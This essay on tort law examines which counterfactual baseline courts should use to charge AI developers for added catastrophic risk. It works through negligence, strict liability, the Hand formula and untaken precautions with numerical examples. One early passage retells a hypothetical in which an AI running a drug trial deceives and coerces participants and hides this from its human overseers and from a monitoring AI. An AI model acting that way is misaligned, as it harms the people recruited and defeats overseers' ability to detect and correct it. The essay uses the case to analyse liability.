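# Choosing the baseline for an AI developer's added catastrophic risk

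## Why added risk needs a baseline

An AI developer adds to the risk of a catastrophe when its conduct makes the catastrophe more likely or more severe than it would have been if the developer had acted differently. The imagined world in which it acted differently is the baseline, and the added risk is the risk under the developer's actual conduct minus the risk in the baseline world. Suppose a company releases a model with weak safeguards. The added risk may be large compared with a world without the release and much smaller compared with a world in which the company released the same model with strong safeguards, and both figures can be correct.

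People can discuss AI risk without saying exactly what they are comparing it to, but charging a developer for added risk requires a definite baseline. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that American courts use lawsuits over small AI accidents to make developers pay for catastrophes that could have happened but did not. A jury would then need to put a dollar figure on the risk the developer added, which it could not do without a baseline. The candidate baselines come from ordinary tort law.

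### Tort law in outline

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil's examples include car accidents, punches in the face and medical malpractice. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company responsible (the defendant), usually for money. Economists value tort liability for its effect on behavior. Without it, when a developer sells access to a model that injures a bystander, neither the developer nor the customer bears the loss, and the price does not reflect it. Liability makes the developer pay for the injury, which gives it a reason to prevent such injuries.

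Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan (2026), who defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Some states may come to treat AI models as products, which would subject them to the partly stricter rules of products liability, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

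Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm their activity causes, however carefully they carried it out. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Each must pay for the resulting injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil wants the same rule for frontier AI development.

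Compensatory damages are the usual remedy under either rule. According to a New York opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Tort Damages*, their purpose is to restore the injured person, as far as possible, to the position they would have occupied "had the wrong not occurred". Even the most routine award therefore requires a baseline. That baseline is easier to set because the harm has already happened, and a court can start from medical bills, lost income and damaged property.

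Punitive damages are money awarded beyond the plaintiff's own loss, to punish or deter. The same New York opinion allows them only for conduct that is intentional, malicious, outrageous or similar. Calandrillo (2012) argues that this restriction makes no sense if the purpose is deterrence. A defendant that has escaped liability before, by design or by luck, has paid for only part of the harm it caused, and a punitive award can make up the difference even if nobody behaved outrageously. If a company pays for only one in four of its accidents, it has adequate reason to avoid them only if that one costs it four times the damage. Weil extends this reasoning to harms that no defendant could ever pay for.

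### Harm too large to pay for

Compensatory damages cannot cover some harms. After human extinction, there would be no one to sue and no court to hear the case. A lesser disaster might leave survivors without a working legal system. Some smaller disasters would leave the courts working, but the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any insurance it could have bought. All of these count as uninsurable harm.

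The threshold is uncertain. Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently usually cover at most about $10 billion. Filan calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths, since American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Weil's paper used a much higher threshold of $1 trillion. In the interview, Weil suggested that courts start with a low threshold and let a developer raise it by showing that it can buy more coverage. For comparison, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

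A developer that would lose everything in a $1 trillion disaster has nothing more to lose in a $10 trillion one, so the threat of a larger judgment gives it no additional reason for care. Compulsory insurance raises the amount that can be recovered, but an insurer could not pay for an extreme catastrophe either. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) therefore expects premiums to barely reflect such risks. This leaves a serious gap if, as Weil maintains, most of the expected harm from AI lies in truly catastrophic scenarios. Readers who think such scenarios far-fetched will see much less expected harm to charge developers for.

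Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier, after a near miss. A near miss is an accident whose damages can be paid but which could plausibly have been an uninsurable catastrophe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the fullest example. An AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug has trouble recruiting participants honestly. Instead of telling its human overseers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it hides this from both the humans and a less capable but more trusted AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

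The people who deployed the system were lucky that it gave itself away over a single drug trial. A system willing to deceive them might have hidden that willingness until it could do far more damage in pursuit of a larger goal. Perhaps this one had narrow goals or a short time horizon, but nobody could have been confident beforehand that its failure would be so limited.

Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, a multiple of 200. Weil acknowledges that present doctrine is an obstacle, since it requires malice or recklessness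 and courts are reluctant to approve punitive awards many times larger than compensatory damages.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a second example, in which training and deploying a system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The developer would owe one millionth of the value of human extinction, spread across the cases where damages can be paid and that are correlated with that risk. Weil does not put a dollar value on extinction, but at Filan's figure of $10 million per life, eight billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion. The developer would then owe $80 billion, not counting future generations.

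Weil circulated the paper in January 2024, and Ramakrishnan lists it as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. In July 2026 Weil was still arguing for the paper's proposal, punitive damages in near-miss cases, alongside the newer case for compulsory insurance.

### What N measures

Weil defines N, the sum to be charged, as "the total expected practically non-compensable harm arising from the defendant's conduct". The full formula divides N among the plaintiffs. Several things about N are reasonably clear. It measures the harm expected from the particular system, not the chance that some AI, somewhere, will cause a catastrophe. It is fixed at the time of the "key tortious act", which Weil takes to mean training or deployment. The estimate should be one that a reasonable person would have made at that time with the information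 the defendant had or should have had. The jury may pick any number within the reasonable range.

Weil is less settled on how the accident itself should affect the estimate. Under the paper's rule, as Weil quotes it, evaluators may use the accident to choose which routes to catastrophe to study, but may not revise the probabilities because of it. But speaking to Filan, Weil said a jury could do some updating, because how a failure happened can reveal what the developer knew or should have known.

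None of this supplies a baseline. In the usual sense, harm arises from conduct if it would not have occurred without that conduct, so the result depends on how one describes the conduct being removed. In the drug trial, the conduct could be described as deploying the system, and removing it leaves no system at all. It could also be described as deploying the system with a monitor too weak to catch it. Removing only that failing leaves the same system recruiting patients under a better monitor. The risk present in this second scenario but not in the first is the residual risk, which remains when the developer carries out the activity with reasonable care.

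Weil's wording gives some support to each reading. In the extinction example, the risk came from "training and deploying the system", which suggests a comparison with doing neither. But Weil described the quantity to Filan as the risk from "deploying the specific system that you deployed in the way you did", and the last five words bring in the manner of deployment. The 2026 essay refers to the catastrophe that a developer's "practices" nearly caused, and "practices" could fit either reading.

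The $2 billion in the drug-trial example depends on the first reading. If *H* is the harm a catastrophe would do, *p* its probability under the developer's actual conduct and *b* its probability in the baseline world, then

N = (*p* − *b*) × *H*.

Weil multiplies the whole 0.2 percent by $1 trillion, which in effect sets *b* at zero, a natural choice for a short illustration. Zero would be right if the alternative was no deployment and nobody else would have created the same danger, but too low if the alternative was a careful deployment that still carried some of the 0.2 percent. A court could not easily tell which alternative to use from the liability rule, because Weil wants these punitive damages to be available in ordinary negligence cases as well as under strict liability.

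### Three baselines

The no-deployment baseline is the world in which the developer did not carry out the activity that created the risk. It is based on strict liability, under which someone who blasts with dynamite pays for the harm even if they were careful. The matching comparison is a world without the blasting. In the drug trial, the baseline is a world in which human staff recruited the patients. The added risk measured against this baseline includes the residual risk.

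"Deployment" here can mean training, internal use or release, and which one is at issue can change the answer. Ramakrishnan points out that a model can do damage before any customer uses it, because the developer is using it internally or because a thief has copied its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Those dangers count as added risk if a lawsuit concerns the decision to train the model at all, but not if it concerns only the release, because they then already exist in the baseline world.

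The reasonable-care baseline is the world in which the developer carried out the same activity with the precautions the law required. Negligence law uses this comparison. The risk that remains despite those precautions exists in both the actual world and the baseline, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A developer that took every required precaution has therefore added no risk by this measure, even if its model remained dangerous. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff must name an untaken precaution, which is a particular safety measure the defendant should have adopted. In the drug trial, a more capable monitor would be an obvious candidate.

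The industry-practice baseline is the world in which the developer took the precautions its competitors usually take. It rests on custom, the ordinary practice of a trade, which courts generally treat as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. Custom carries more weight in the professions, especially medicine, and Ramakrishnan notes that the legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have suggested a professional standard of care for AI developers, modeled on medicine's. Against this baseline, a developer exactly as careless as its rivals adds no risk, and a more careful one has negative added risk.

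### The developer's conduct and the rest of the world

Choosing among these baselines determines only how the imagined developer behaves. What else the imagined world contains is a separate question, though people often treat the two as one.

In the drug trial example, the no-deployment baseline assumes that the developer never offers its system. The company testing the drug might then rely on human recruiters, or it might buy a similarly flawed agent from a rival. If it buys the rival's agent, the catastrophic risk without the developer's system is well above zero, so the developer's added risk is smaller, even though the developer's assumed conduct is the same in both cases. The same problem arises under the reasonable-care baseline if the customer would have turned down a better-guarded system and gone to a less scrupulous supplier.

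Two arguments are easy to confuse because both involve competitors. Under the industry-practice baseline, the court looks at what precautions competitors take and imagines the developer taking the same ones. When a defendant argues that a rival would have released a comparable model anyway, only the availability of competitors' models matters, not their precautions. A developer that was less careful than all its competitors could lose on the first argument and still have a serious case on the second.

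AI developers and policy researchers use the term "marginal risk" for risk relative to some baseline, and it often covers two different comparisons. Ramakrishnan writes that the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights openly may be significant, compared with keeping the weights private and serving users under supervision. That comparison varies the developer's conduct. Later in the article, Ramakrishnan imagines a world already full of models capable of serious cyberattacks, in which one more open release might enable some attacks "on the margin". This comparison changes the surroundings as well. Each use is clear in its context, but a jury given a figure for marginal risk without that context could not tell which comparison produced it.

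Other developers' responses can also increase the risk that a developer adds. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it and move closer to the frontier, and the pressure leads OpenAI to rush out a system that causes harm. OpenAI might have been more careful without Meta's release, so a full account of the risk Meta added would include some of the risk from OpenAI's system. Weil thinks it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable for that harm.

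## How much the choice of baseline changes the sum

In a footnote, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing between safety regimes for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. Without any regime, the risk is 2 percent. A basic regime costs $10 million and leaves a risk of 1 percent, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 percent. Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that a developer with only $5 billion in assets has more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability, but the same figures show how far apart the baselines can be.

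| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4.0 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.0 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.0 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.2 billion | $0.40 billion |

The costs and probabilities are Ramakrishnan's, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Ramakrishnan does not specify which regime the developer chose or what its rivals do. We assume that the developer chose the basic regime (*p* is 1 percent and *H* is $200 billion) and that nobody else would have created the same danger if it had stayed out. We also assume that the whole $200 billion is uninsurable. That amount is 40 times the developer's assets, though below the threshold in Weil's paper.

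### The increment under each baseline

Against the no-deployment baseline, *b* is zero and the developer added the whole 1 percent:

N = (0.01 − 0) × $200 billion = $2.0 billion.

The developer gets some credit here for the $10 million it spent on safety. If it had spent nothing, *p* would have been 2 percent and the increment $4.0 billion.

The reasonable-care baseline requires a view on which regime the law demanded. Courts settle that less mechanically than economists do, but the economists' test is a convenient place to start: a precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one costs an extra $40 million and lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is worth $1.0 billion. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs a further $150 million and lowers the risk by 0.4 points, which is worth $800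 million. Both steps save more than they cost, so a careful developer would have adopted the comprehensive regime, and *b* is 0.1 percent:

N = (0.01 − 0.001) × $200 billion = $1.8 billion.

Taking the steps one at a time can change the test's result. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* gives the example of a homeowner whose chimney sparks threaten a neighbor's roof, with an expected loss of $100. A coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and cuts the expected loss to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the last $10. Together, the two coats look worthwhile because they cost $60 and save $100, but the second coat costs three times what it saves.

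The same thing could happen with the safety regimes. Suppose the comprehensive regime cost $1 billion instead of $200 million. A court that compared it directly with the basic regime would wrongly conclude that the developer should have adopted it, because it would save $1.8 billion for an extra $990 million. Most of that saving is available from the advanced regime for an extra $40 million. Moving from there to the comprehensive regime would cost another $950 million and save only $800 million more, so reasonable care would require only the advanced regime and the increment would be $1.0 billion. The developer would owe $800 million less because a regime it never adopted was more expensive, even though its conduct and the danger from its model were the same. The no-deployment figure would still be $2.0 billion.

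The industry-practice baseline depends only on what competitors do, not on a comparison of costs and savings. If they use the advanced regime, *b* is 0.5 percent and the increment is $1.0 billion. If they use the basic regime, as the developer did, the increment is zero. If they use no safety regime, the increment is −$2.0 billion, which would make the developer a benefactor even though it passed up $1.8 billion of safety available for $190 million.

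The sum therefore ranges from nothing to $2.0 billion for the same developer and model, excluding the case of the reckless rivals. Under the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, each plaintiff's award would be proportional to that sum. If 100 equally injured people sued after a near miss, as in Weil's drug trial, each would receive $20 million in punitive damages under the no-deployment baseline and $18 million under the reasonable-care baseline. Under the industry-practice baseline, each would receive $10 million or nothing, depending on the rivals.

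### When the best precautions leave most of the risk

In this example, the no-deployment and reasonable-care figures differ by only a tenth, but only because the comprehensive regime works so well. Because the probabilities would be so rough, a court might reasonably decide that the difference was not worth arguing about.

Suppose instead that the best available regime still cost $200 million but left a risk of 0.8 percent, with no option between it and the basic regime, and that the developer again chose the basic regime. (The 0.8 percent is a figure invented for comparison, not Ramakrishnan's.) The better regime would cost an extra $190 million and reduce the expected loss by 0.2 percent of $200 billion, or $400 million, so reasonable care would still require it.

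| Baseline | Increment if the best regime leaves 0.1% | Increment if the best regime leaves 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Reasonable care | $1.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Industry practice, rivals use the best regime | $1.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Industry practice, rivals use the basic regime | $0 | $0 |

The no-deployment figure stays the same because it depends only on the risk the developer actually created. The reasonable-care figure falls by more than three quarters because reasonable care would now have reduced that risk by much less.

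If *r* is the probability of catastrophe when the developer deploys with reasonable care, and the risk without deployment is zero, then

*pH* = (*p* − *r*)*H* + *rH*.

The total increment equals the increment from carelessness plus the residual risk. In the original example, the total of $2.0 billion consists of $1.8 billion from carelessness and $0.2 billion of residual risk. In the variant, the total is also $2.0 billion, but $0.4 billion comes from carelessness and $1.6 billion is residual risk.

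The no-deployment charge divided by the reasonable-care charge is *p*/(*p* − *r*). The size of the catastrophe, *H*, cancels out, so two experts who agree on *p* and *r* should agree on this ratio even if they disagree widely about *H*. The ratio depends only on what share of the actual risk would have remained with reasonable care. If a tenth would have remained, the no-deployment charge is about 1.1 times the reasonable-care charge. If half would have remained, it is twice as large, and if four fifths would have remained, as in the variant, it is five times as large. The choice between these two baselines therefore matters most when careful deployment would still carry most of the risk. In the extreme case, reasonable care would have removed none of it. That would happen in the variant if the better regime cost more than $410 million, because it would no longer be worth buying. The developer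 with the basic regime would then owe nothing against the reasonable-care baseline, despite a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion catastrophe.

Shavell's *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability* (2024) builds the same division into a formal model of negligence, in which a party does not know which of three states the world is in. In the safe state, no harm occurs whatever the party does. In the risky state, harm occurs only if the party carries out the activity carelessly. In the dangerous state, harm occurs if the party carries out the activity, even carefully. The original example corresponds to a 0.9 percent chance of the risky state and a 0.1 percent chance of the dangerous one. In the variant, those chances are 0.2 percent and 0.8 percent, so four out of five catastrophes would have happened even with the best regime in place.

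### Which case is closer to AI

In the economics of accidents, it is not unusual for a large residual risk to remain even when better precautions exist, because those precautions can cost more than they save. In the standard example from Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, an accident would cause a loss of 100, and its probability is 15 percent if no care is taken. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent. Moderate care is worth its cost because it reduces expected losses by 5, but high care would cost another 3 and reduce them by only 2 more. The optimal level of care therefore leaves 10 of the original 15 in expected losses. For an injurer who took no care, the no-deployment figure would be 15, three times the reasonable-care figure of 5.

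Residual risk can also be high because courts leave some choices out when they judge whether someone took reasonable care. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the benefits of driving an SUV instead of a lighter sedan justified the extra danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies similarly. They would ask whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with those particular features at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling such systems. If that is right, the danger from a model's basic design would mostly count as residual risk. Even in the original example, a court might treat only the advanced regime as well established, which would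 cut the reasonable-care figure from $1.8 billion to $1.0 billion.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about how narrow the inquiry has to be, and thinks a court could find the release itself negligent if the remaining danger was too great. Reasonable care would then have meant not releasing the model, so in the variant *r* would drop from 0.8 percent to zero and both baselines would give $2.0 billion. The gap between the baselines is therefore widest where the remaining danger is large but a court would still have found a careful release reasonable.

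Nobody has measured *r* for a frontier model well enough to settle which example is more realistic, but there is some reason to take the variant seriously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a rapidly widening gap between the power of AI systems and people's ability to control them. Employees' fears don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and a company that keeps such a model unreleased has not created the risks of releasing it. But if the fears are justified, the safeguards now available would leave much of the danger in place, and the two baselines would diverge.

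### The effect on the developer's choice

The size of the charge also affects whether the developer buys the better regime. Under negligence, a developer that takes due care owes nothing. If a careless developer were certain to pay, even the smallest reasonable-care charge in these examples would be enough to make the better regime worth buying, since $400 million is more than the $190 million the developer saved by staying with the basic regime. But a careless developer may escape the charge if there is no near miss or the victims cannot prove their case.

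Shavell calculates that care becomes the cheaper option once the chance of having to pay exceeds the cost of care divided by the charge. In the variant, a developer facing the reasonable-care charge would buy the better regime only if it thought its chance of having to pay was above 47.5 percent ($190 million divided by $400 million). If a court found it negligent but measured the charge against no deployment, a chance above 9.5 percent would be enough. In the original example, the corresponding thresholds are 10.6 percent and 9.5 percent, so the choice of baseline would rarely change what the developer did.

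The larger charge would make a court's mistake about how much care was due very expensive. Under that combination of rules, a developer just short of due care would owe about $1.6 billion in the variant, almost all of it for danger it could have created without charge by being slightly more careful. Strict liability avoids this sudden jump, because the careful developer would also pay for the residual risk. But buying the better regime would then save only $400 million, lowering the bill from $2.0 billion to $1.6 billion, and the developer would again need to expect at least a 47.5 percent chance of paying for the regime to be worth its cost.

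## Reasonable care and the precaution that was not taken

The calculations so far assumed that a court could see every safety regime open to the developer, with its cost and remaining risk, and pick the best one. Real courts have much less information. In a negligence case, the plaintiff usually names a precaution that the defendant could have taken, and the two sides argue about that precaution. The choice of precaution affects the baseline as well as liability, because the baseline is the world in which the developer took it.

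### The Hand formula

A famous judicial version of the economists' test for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke away from its mooring, hit another vessel and sank. The bargee in charge of it had been away for about 21 hours without an excuse. The owner of the cargo sued, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was negligent in leaving it unattended. As Perry (2023) recounts in *Harmful Precautions*, Judge Learned Hand named three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the resulting harm (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was liable if B was less than P times L, and Hand concluded that B was less.

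Read literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole risk, which would be a mistake if the precaution removed only part of it. Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, points out that Hand actually compared the burden of one specific precaution with the amount of risk it would have eliminated. If *p* is the probability of harm under the defendant's actual conduct, *q* the probability with the precaution and *H* the size of the harm, a precaution is due when

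*B* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

The right-hand side has the same form as the increment, and the two are equal if the named precaution is the only difference between the developer's conduct and reasonable care.

Jurors rarely hear about the cost-benefit formula. California's standard instruction tells them only to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Grady (2019) argues in *The American Negligence Rule* that cost-benefit analysis mainly limits what juries may do. A judge can reject a claim when the burden of the precaution would have exceeded its benefit, but juries may forgive conduct that fails the cost-benefit test, such as a surgical team's failure to remove a sponge. The formula is therefore a better guide to which claims against an AI developer a judge would reject than to which ones a jury would accept.

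### Fixing a level of care or naming a precaution

In the standard economic model, the court first finds the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. A defendant who took less care than that is negligent. Jain (2024), in *A Note on the Logical Relationship between Two Different Notions of Negligence*, contrasts this with a definition that law professor Mark Grady pioneered. On Grady's definition, a party is negligent if it failed to take an available precaution whose cost was less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

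The economists' version requires far more information than Grady's. To find the ideal level of care for a frontier model, a court would have to compare combinations of tests, filters, access limits and security measures, most of which nobody has tried. Under Grady's version, the court needs to know only the costs and benefits of the precautions that the plaintiff says the developer should have taken. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel, 2007) cites several legal scholars who find that courts and juries work in this second way.

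In theory, the two approaches can lead to the same level of care. Guttel quotes the economists Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen, who compare a court to a climber in fog who can reach the top of a smooth mountain by always going up. Each time a court finds that a further precaution was worthwhile, defendants adopt it, until no worthwhile precaution remains. This works best when there are many similar cases and the technology changes slowly. AI developers replace their models so quickly that a court might decide what care one model required only after most users had moved on to another.

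### Grady's two tests

Grady set out this account in a 1989 article, *Untaken Precautions*. Courts consider whether any of the precautions the plaintiff alleges had expected benefits greater than its costs, given what the defendant had already done. The plaintiff must also show that the precaution would have prevented the injury. Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates*, calls these requirements cost effectiveness and causal effectiveness.

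A plaintiff can pass the first test and fail the second. Grady's example is a motorist who drives through a school zone at 45 miles per hour and hits a child. If the car left a 90-foot skid mark, that is good evidence that a slower car would have stopped in time. But if the child jumped out from behind a bush directly in front of the car, only a driver going perhaps one mile per hour could have avoided the collision. The motorist was careless in both cases, but the carelessness caused only the first accident. Courts call the second an "unavoidable accident", by which they mean only that reasonable care would not have prevented it. An AI accident that comes from residual risk is unavoidable in the same sense.

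A larger precaution would have prevented more accidents, which makes causation easier for the plaintiff to prove, but it usually costs more and is easier for the defendant to attack as unreasonable. In the running example, if each safety regime prevents near misses in the same proportion as catastrophes, the advanced regime would have prevented half the accidents that happen under the basic regime, and the comprehensive regime would have prevented nine tenths.

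| Precaution the plaintiff names | Extra cost over the basic regime | Expected harm removed | Chance it would have prevented the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced regime | $40 million | $1.0 billion | 50% |
| Comprehensive regime costing $200 million | $190 million | $1.8 billion | 90% |
| Comprehensive regime costing $1 billion | $990 million | $1.8 billion | 90% |
| Comprehensive regime costing $2.5 billion | $2.49 billion | $1.8 billion | 90% |

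The advanced regime is easy to defend as reasonable, since it saves 25 times what it costs. But a plaintiff must ordinarily show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and the advanced regime's 50 percent chance of doing so falls just short. Unless something about the accident itself pointed to the missing safeguards, the plaintiff would do better to argue that the developer should have adopted the comprehensive regime. That argument works if the comprehensive regime costs $200 million. At $2.5 billion, it costs more than it saves, and the plaintiff must rely on the advanced regime, with a weak case on causation.

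### How much counts as one precaution

The $1 billion comprehensive regime is harder to classify because it is worth its price compared with the basic regime, but not as a further step from the advanced one. In the economists' model, reasonable care therefore requires only the advanced regime. Grady thinks courts would let the plaintiff treat the whole upgrade from basic to comprehensive as a single precaution, and Fennell defends this approach.

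Fennell uses the example of a cricket club with no fence. A ball leaves the field at a height of just under eight feet and hits a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and saved $1,200 in accidents. The first six feet would have cost $800 and saved $1,100, so the last two would have cost $200 and saved only $100. The best fence was therefore six feet high, which would not have stopped the ball. The club is liable if the plaintiff can treat all eight feet as one precaution, but not if the club can separate the six feet it should have built from the two it could reasonably leave out.

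Fennell sides with the plaintiff because defendants do not know exactly how much care a court will require. In a second set of figures, each extra foot of fence costs $100, the sixth foot saves $175 in accidents and the seventh saves $75. Suppose the club pays only for accidents that the ideal six-foot fence would have prevented. If it builds to five feet, it saves $100 on the fence but faces $175 in liability, so it ends up $75 worse off than at six feet. If it builds to seven feet, it spends another $100 and its liability stays at zero. A club unsure of the required height will therefore tend to build too low, even though the seventh foot would waste only $25 for society as a whole.

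If the club instead had to pay for every accident while its fence was too low, it would tend to build too high. Grady's rule falls between the two. The less the defendant did, the larger the precaution the plaintiff can justify. A club with a five-foot fence would pay for a ball that only a seven-foot fence would have stopped, because two more feet cost $200 and save $250, but not for a ball that required eight feet, because three more feet cost $300 and save $275.

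The AI developer is in a similar position if the comprehensive regime costs $1 billion. Because it chose the basic regime, a plaintiff can claim that it should have adopted the comprehensive one, and the increment measured against that precaution is $1.8 billion. If the developer had spent another $40 million on the advanced regime, the plaintiff could no longer justify the comprehensive one, and the increment would be zero. The baseline then depends on what the developer actually did, which is odd for a standard of care.

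Fennell offers a way around this, which is to keep reasonable care fixed at the six-foot fence and use the larger precaution only to decide whether a careless defendant must pay for a particular accident. A court could then hold the AI developer liable for a near miss because it lacked the comprehensive regime, but still measure its added catastrophic risk against the advanced regime. The increment would be $1.0 billion. This seems the better approach for the catastrophe charge, because the other $800 million is risk that would have remained even with reasonable care.

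Treating precautions as packages also stops defendants from choosing a convenient alternative after the fact. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that California law accepted in place of one. In Fennell's illustration, a sign costs $100 and saves $120, while a lifeguard costs $500 and saves $510. A motel with a sign could defend its lack of a lifeguard by showing that switching would cost another $400 and save only another $390, but a motel with neither could not use that defense. By the same logic, an AI developer that had neither tested nor monitored its model could not avoid liability by saying that it would have chosen whichever one would have missed the problem.

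A court must also decide over what period to judge the defendant's behavior. Fennell notes that tort law judges drivers by the moment of inattention that caused the accident, even if they had driven carefully for years. It is more natural to judge a machine with a known error rate by its whole record. If an automated monitor misses one dangerous request in a million, the developer could argue that no better monitor was worth the cost. But if a human reviewer ignored one flagged request, the plaintiff could point to that lapse.

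Fennell thinks this difference supports strict liability for automated processes. It would also affect the size of the catastrophe charge. A better monitor could have made the world much safer, but the danger might have been almost as great if the reviewer had read one more flag. A plaintiff who won by naming a single lapse could therefore end up with a very small increment.

### Strategic precautions and harmful ones

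The focus on untaken precautions can encourage parties to take wasteful ones. Guttel imagines a factory whose pollution does $90 of damage to a nearby house. The homeowner can prevent the damage with $70 of special paint, but only if the factory also installs a $50 filter. Together these cost $120, more than the harm, so neither is worth buying. But once the homeowner has painted, the filter looks like a $50 precaution that would prevent $90 of harm. The factory must then install it or pay for the damage, so the homeowner saves $20 by spending $70 to avoid a $90 loss.

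The party causing the harm can use the same trick. Guttel changes the damage to $130 and supposes that the factory's goods are worth only $100, so the factory should ideally shut down. If the factory installs the filter first, the cheapest remaining precaution is the homeowner's paint. The factory then avoids liability and makes $50, while society loses $20.

An AI developer might similarly supply its customers with a logging tool that is useful only if they hire people to read the logs. After an accident, the developer could argue that the customers failed to take the cheapest remaining precaution, even if the tool and the staff together cost more than they were worth. Guttel proposes a broader test that would let courts detect such strategic investments, but acknowledges that courts would not always have the necessary information.

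Precautions can also harm people outside the lawsuit. In Perry's example, a bus driver could slow down at a personal cost of $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500. Under the usual Hand formula, failing to slow down is negligent. But the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and the delay would deprive patients of $480 worth of care. The total cost of slowing down is therefore $530, which is more than the $500 it saves. Judge Richard Posner made the same point in *Halek v. United States* (1999), and Perry finds that courts have rarely acted on it. Perry would count such costs if they were reasonably foreseeable.

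Counting these side effects could matter a great deal for AI safeguards. In the original version of the running example, moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one saves $650 million more than it costs the developer. If the comprehensive regime also cost other people more than $650 million, for instance by refusing legitimate medical or security work, reasonable care would no longer require it. Some side effects could themselves be catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan notes that models capable of cyberattacks can also help defenders, so a safeguard that withheld these abilities from both attackers and defenders could make some attacks more dangerous. The baseline should include any such extra risk too.

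### The alternative design in products liability

The reasonable alternative design in products liability is a close counterpart to the untaken precaution. A plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective usually points to a safer version that the manufacturer could feasibly have made. The baseline is then a world in which the same company sold that version.

States differ on which side must prove what. Under one California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors weigh the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design, but the plaintiff can win without proving that one existed. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a manufacturer may be liable even without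 an alternative design if its product is very dangerous and has little social value. Frontier models are too useful to fit that exception easily.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product. Ramakrishnan thinks the design test suits some claims about AI better than others. If a developer's standing instructions told a model to please its users, a plaintiff can describe a version with different instructions. But most of a model's behavior emerges from an automated search during training, not from the developer's direct design, and a plaintiff's only complaint about the design may be that the developer failed to test the result. Asking jurors to imagine an alternative design is then a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done. The design test also fits poorly when employees fail to stop someone from misusing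 a model that works as intended.

### Precautions an AI plaintiff could name

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to TIME, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. *Raine v. OpenAI* shows how plaintiffs choose precautions when the defendant is a frontier developer, although the case is not about catastrophic risk.

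The family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by one day. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. In June 2026, other plaintiffs made the same allegation about testing in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In its answer to the Raines, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI maintains that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed.

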